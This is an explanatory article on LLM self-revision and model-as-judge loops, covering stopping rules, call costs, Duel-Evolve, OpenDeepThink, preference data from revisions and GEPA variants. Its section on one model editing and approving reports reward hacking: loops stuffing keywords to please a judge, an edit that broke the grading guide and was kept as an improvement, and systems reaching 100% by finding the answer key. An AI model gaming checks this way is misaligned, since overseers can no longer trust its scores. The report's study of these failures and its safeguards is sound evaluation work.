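A patient stopping rule wastes rounds once the revisions stop making a difference. A judge with no preference accepts half of them, so the loop runs for another six rounds on average and replaces the text three times without improving it. If a revision must win in both presentation orders, the same judge rejects 75% of them, and the loop ends after about three rounds and 0.8 replacements on average. A patient stopping rule therefore works best with a strict acceptance rule.

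A limit on the number of rounds is still useful, because even a strict rule will accept a worse revision if the loop tries enough of them. If the judge picks a slightly worse revision 40% of the time, that revision has only a 1.2% chance of winning at least eight of ten verdicts. Over 20 such revisions, the chance that at least one is accepted is 22%.

### The cost in model calls

The next table shows the number of calls for three designs. One revises a single draft five times, with one call per revision, and the other two use six independent drafts.

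| Design | Calls |
|---|---|
| Keep every revision | 6 |
| One verdict per revision | 11 |
| Verdicts in both orders | 16 |
| Verdicts in both orders, against the last version and the original | Up to 24 |
| Ten verdicts per revision | 56 |
| Six drafts, knockout tournament in both orders | 16 |
| Six drafts, every pair in both orders | 36 |

A verdict usually costs less than a revision if the model answers with a single letter, and about as much if it reasons first.

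With 16 calls, a developer can either revise one draft five times, with verdicts in both orders, or write six drafts and hold a tournament. Independent drafts don't inherit one another's errors, which helps when a model tends to copy faults from the text it is given, but they also can't build on one another.

The evidence on which to choose is mixed. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) studies translating ordinary statements into formal logic that a computer can check. Revising with the checker's feedback produced more accepted translations than ten independent drafts on all three datasets where there was room to improve. Self-Refine, which didn't receive that feedback, did significantly worse than the strongest method that revises a single draft. The advantage of revision there seems to depend on outside feedback.

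Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, combined the two approaches, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as both writer and judge. The model writes 20 solutions to a programming problem and compares each with four others. A Bradley-Terry ranking then decides which quarter to discard. The model rewrites the rest using the criticisms from the comparisons, and the top quarter also survives unchanged. After three rounds, each solution faces ten others in a final ranking. The number of calls is

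$$\underbrace{20}_{\text{drafts}} + 3\,\big(\underbrace{40}_{\text{comparisons}} + \underbrace{15}_{\text{rewrites}}\big) + \underbrace{100}_{\text{final ranking}} = 285$$

On 64 hard problems, a single draft was correct 11% of the time, the top-ranked of the 20 drafts 23%, and the final choice 50%. With a similar number of calls (300), six rounds of Self-Refine followed by separate scoring of each solution reached 41%. The average solution was about equally good under both methods (36% and 33%), so most of the 9-point gap came from choosing between solutions.

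The comparisons also helped with rewriting. In a test on 500 solutions, a rewrite without criticism fixed 16% of the wrong ones and broke 2% of the right ones. A rewrite with criticisms from four comparisons fixed 24% and broke 3%. A pipeline that already collects verdicts from comparisons can therefore request a short reason with each one and pass it to the next revision.

### Why Duel-Evolve pools its verdicts

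Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, also use one model to write and judge, but they keep every comparison and use all of them to decide what to do next. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes several candidate answers to a problem.
2. The model compares selected pairs in both orders. The software discards any pair on which the verdict changes with the order.
3. A Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model turns all the verdicts so far into an estimated score for each candidate, with a measure of uncertainty.
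4. The software draws a random plausible score for each candidate from its estimate and pairs the candidates with the highest draws for the next comparisons. It drops candidates that are almost certainly not the best.
5. It chooses parents in a similar way, adding some recent candidates whose scores are still uncertain. The model sees the parents with their scores and writes new candidates.
6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and the candidate with the highest estimated score is the answer.

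The random draws in step 4 are known as Thompson sampling. Candidates with high scores often get high draws, and those with uncertain scores occasionally do, so the comparisons go to texts that could still be the best.

The estimated scores θ in step 3 are those that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{verdicts}} \log \sigma(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

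The first part rewards scores that fit the verdicts. The second part pulls all scores toward zero, more strongly when the constant *s* is small. Without the second part, a candidate that won its only comparison would get an infinite score and rank above one that had won nine of its ten.

The small model Gemma-3-4b reached 94% accuracy on 150 multiple-choice maths questions from MathBench. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten rounds, and the remaining 140 rounds added only 4 points. The final score was 20 percentage points above the strongest alternative, *Feedback Descent*, according to the abstract, and 22 points above it according to the results section. The researchers had to rebuild *Feedback Descent* from its description because no code was public.

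In *Duel-Evolve*, the larger Gemma-3-27b reached 37.4% on 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The full paper reports a lead of more than 12 points over the other iterative methods, while the abstract on the ICLR conference website reports more than 11. The smaller figure is safer to quote, and the difference is about one problem. The judge also saw how each program performed on a few public tests, so this result doesn't depend only on the model's preferences.

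Using the same kind of verdicts to choose the best of many independent samples came fairly close to the full method on LiveCodeBench but did little on MathBench, so the new candidates written from good parents seem to have mattered more for the maths questions. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, by Wu, Verma and colleagues, allocates comparisons in the same way to choose between prompts with a fixed number of verdicts.

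Pooling works because independent errors cancel out. If a verdict is right with probability *q*, the majority of *n* independent verdicts is right with probability

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

If a judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 verdicts has an 85% chance of being right, and one over 101 verdicts has a 98% chance. The Bradley-Terry model also uses indirect comparisons. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, A is probably better than B, even if the judge has never compared them.

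By the same arithmetic, a majority vote makes a biased judge less accurate. If the judge picks the better of two texts only 40% of the time, perhaps because the worse one is longer, the majority of 101 verdicts is right 2% of the time. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies these biases, especially in tasks such as summarization or creative writing, where quality is a matter of taste.

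Results from Zhou and colleagues fit this warning. They ran their method on 82 questions from the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The accuracy of the top-ranked answer rose from 56% to 61% in mathematics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, a difference of two answers on only eight questions. Over all the questions, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3%.

### Revisions as training data

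If developers train a model on revisions, a mismatch can affect more than the text being revised. The simplest way to make preference data is to pair each draft with its revision and label the revision as the winner. This requires no judge, but it mislabels every pair in which the revision made the text worse.

The table applies the rates from the first example to 100 pairs.

| Labelling method | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Error rate |
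|---|---|---|---|
| The revision always wins | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Keep only accepted revisions | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| The verdict picks the winner | 100 | 24 | 24% |

With the first method, 40 labels also contradict the model's verdicts, and the verdict is right in 28 of those cases.

The wrong labels do more harm than random errors at the same rate because they all favour the revision. If revisions are usually longer than drafts, the longer text wins most pairs, and training can teach the model to write longer text. Keeping only accepted revisions has the same weakness, since the draft still never wins. Using the verdict to choose the winner has a slightly higher error rate, but it adds pairs in which the draft wins, which makes it harder for the model to learn that anything resembling a revision is better.

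*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, an influential version of the first method. Llama-3-8B answered 32,000 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to each answer, and every revision was labeled the preferred answer. Relatively few of these labels were probably wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, so the result doesn't show that a model can safely label its own revisions this way.

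The researchers compared this with three other sources of pairs on a benchmark of difficult questions. Training on the revisions raised Llama's score by up to 7.65 points. Training on pairs of Llama's own answers, with GPT-4 Turbo picking the winner, raised it by up to 4.65, and ready-made pairs of answers from other models by up to 2.70. Training on pairs that matched Llama's answers with new ones written by GPT-4 Turbo lowered the score with all four methods that learn from pairs.

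The new answers came from the same strong model as the revisions, so the benefit must have come largely from the small differences within each pair. A new answer differs from the original in many ways unrelated to quality. On a second benchmark, however, pairs of Llama's own answers did better than the revisions.

Light edits isolate what changed, but they also produce the pairs in which the winner is hardest to identify. Using a stronger reviser avoids this problem, while a model that revises its own work needs some filter. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) keeps a revision for training only if it wins a comparison. The 2025 work on consistency between internal rewards trained the model to write using only pairs on which both internal rewards agreed. Constitutional AI used revisions as examples to imitate. This avoids labelling the draft as the loser, but still teaches the model any faults the revisions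 contain.

### When one model edits and approves

An acceptance step helps most when the judge makes different mistakes from the reviser. If one model does both jobs, some bad revisions come from false beliefs that also affect its verdict. Suppose that in the first example, half of the worse revisions come from such beliefs, and the judge accepts these as often as real improvements, 80% of the time. It then accepts 55% of all worse revisions instead of 30%, and the share of accepted revisions that are better than the original text falls from 80% to 69%.

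When a loop runs without people, nobody notices such errors, and the search for higher scores favours edits that exploit them. Wahi (September 2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven kinds of failure from several months of running such loops, mostly on legal documents. In these loops, models from one family diagnosed errors in another model's work, proposed changes to its prompt and graded the proposals.

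Some of the failures were errors of judgment. A judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness although it leaked memory until it crashed, while a human expert gave it 1. In another case, the judge favored explanations that contained certain keywords, and the loop came to put those keywords into every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the system was no better at finding problems in contracts.

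Other failures came from the software and data around the judge. One edit replaced the judge's whole grading guide with a placeholder. This made the judge's output unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. That score happened to be closer to the human average than the real scores were, so the loop adopted the edit as an improvement. In another case, a bug had labeled contracts without required tax clauses as acceptable, and the loop deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the labels. A check from outside the model can therefore mislead a loop just as badly if nobody verifies the check.

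Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help. Its exact agreement with the reference scores for code quality went from 46% to 43%. Asking for the explanation before the score, with the same grading guide, raised agreement to 52%.

Wahi lets fixed rules and measured results overrule the judge. A program first checks that an edit is small and that the prompt still works. A model then reviews the edit, and the loop reruns the tests and undoes the edit if the results get worse. In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed the model's review and then lowered the results, in one case from 89% to 33%. The test sets also include a case that can't be passed honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Earlier, some systems had scored 100% by finding the answer key in their files, including one whose true score was 68%.

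The outside check used by far the most tokens. In the one run with full records, running the tests took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing, editing and reviewing took about 15,000.

The report covers one model family, and most of its test sets have fewer than 20 cases. A model also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores for code quality. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen elsewhere.

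### When self-judgment is enough

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*. They started with GEPA, a method in which a model reads a system's failures and rewrites its prompt. GEPA normally accepts a new prompt if it scores higher on examples with known answers. The researchers instead had the model compare the outputs of the old and new prompts on three examples, and accepted the new prompt if it won at least as many comparisons as the old one. The same model did the tasks and judged the outputs.

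They report that the best variant of their method matched or beat GEPA in all 20 combinations of model and task. That overstates the result, because they chose the best of six variants after seeing the test scores. Individual variants give a fairer comparison. The table covers the 12 combinations that used Qwen3 models.

| Role of the model's verdicts | Better than GEPA | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
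| Accept or reject each new prompt | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Also choose which prompt to revise next | 6 | 1 | 5 |

In the first row, known answers still decided which accepted prompt to build on. Without them, the largest loss was on questions that require combining facts from several documents, with 59% accuracy against 77% for GEPA. Both variants also used examples with known answers to pick the final prompt. So a model's verdicts can replace much of the outside checking, but these experiments did not remove all of it.

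Self-judgment did well mostly on tasks with answers that a model can check, such as mathematics, code and explicit instructions. For a paragraph about a closed bridge, a program can also check the length, and a model given the town's announcement can check that the detour is correct. The model's verdict has the least support on matters of taste, such as whether the new opening is livelier.

Occasional human checks can show whether the acceptance step works on such texts. Suppose an editor compares 60 randomly chosen accepted revisions with their drafts, without knowing which is which, and finds 12 of the revisions worse. The estimated error rate among accepted revisions is 20%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 32%. The editor should also read some of the rejected revisions, because a judge that rejects nearly everything can have a low error rate and still reject most of the improvements.
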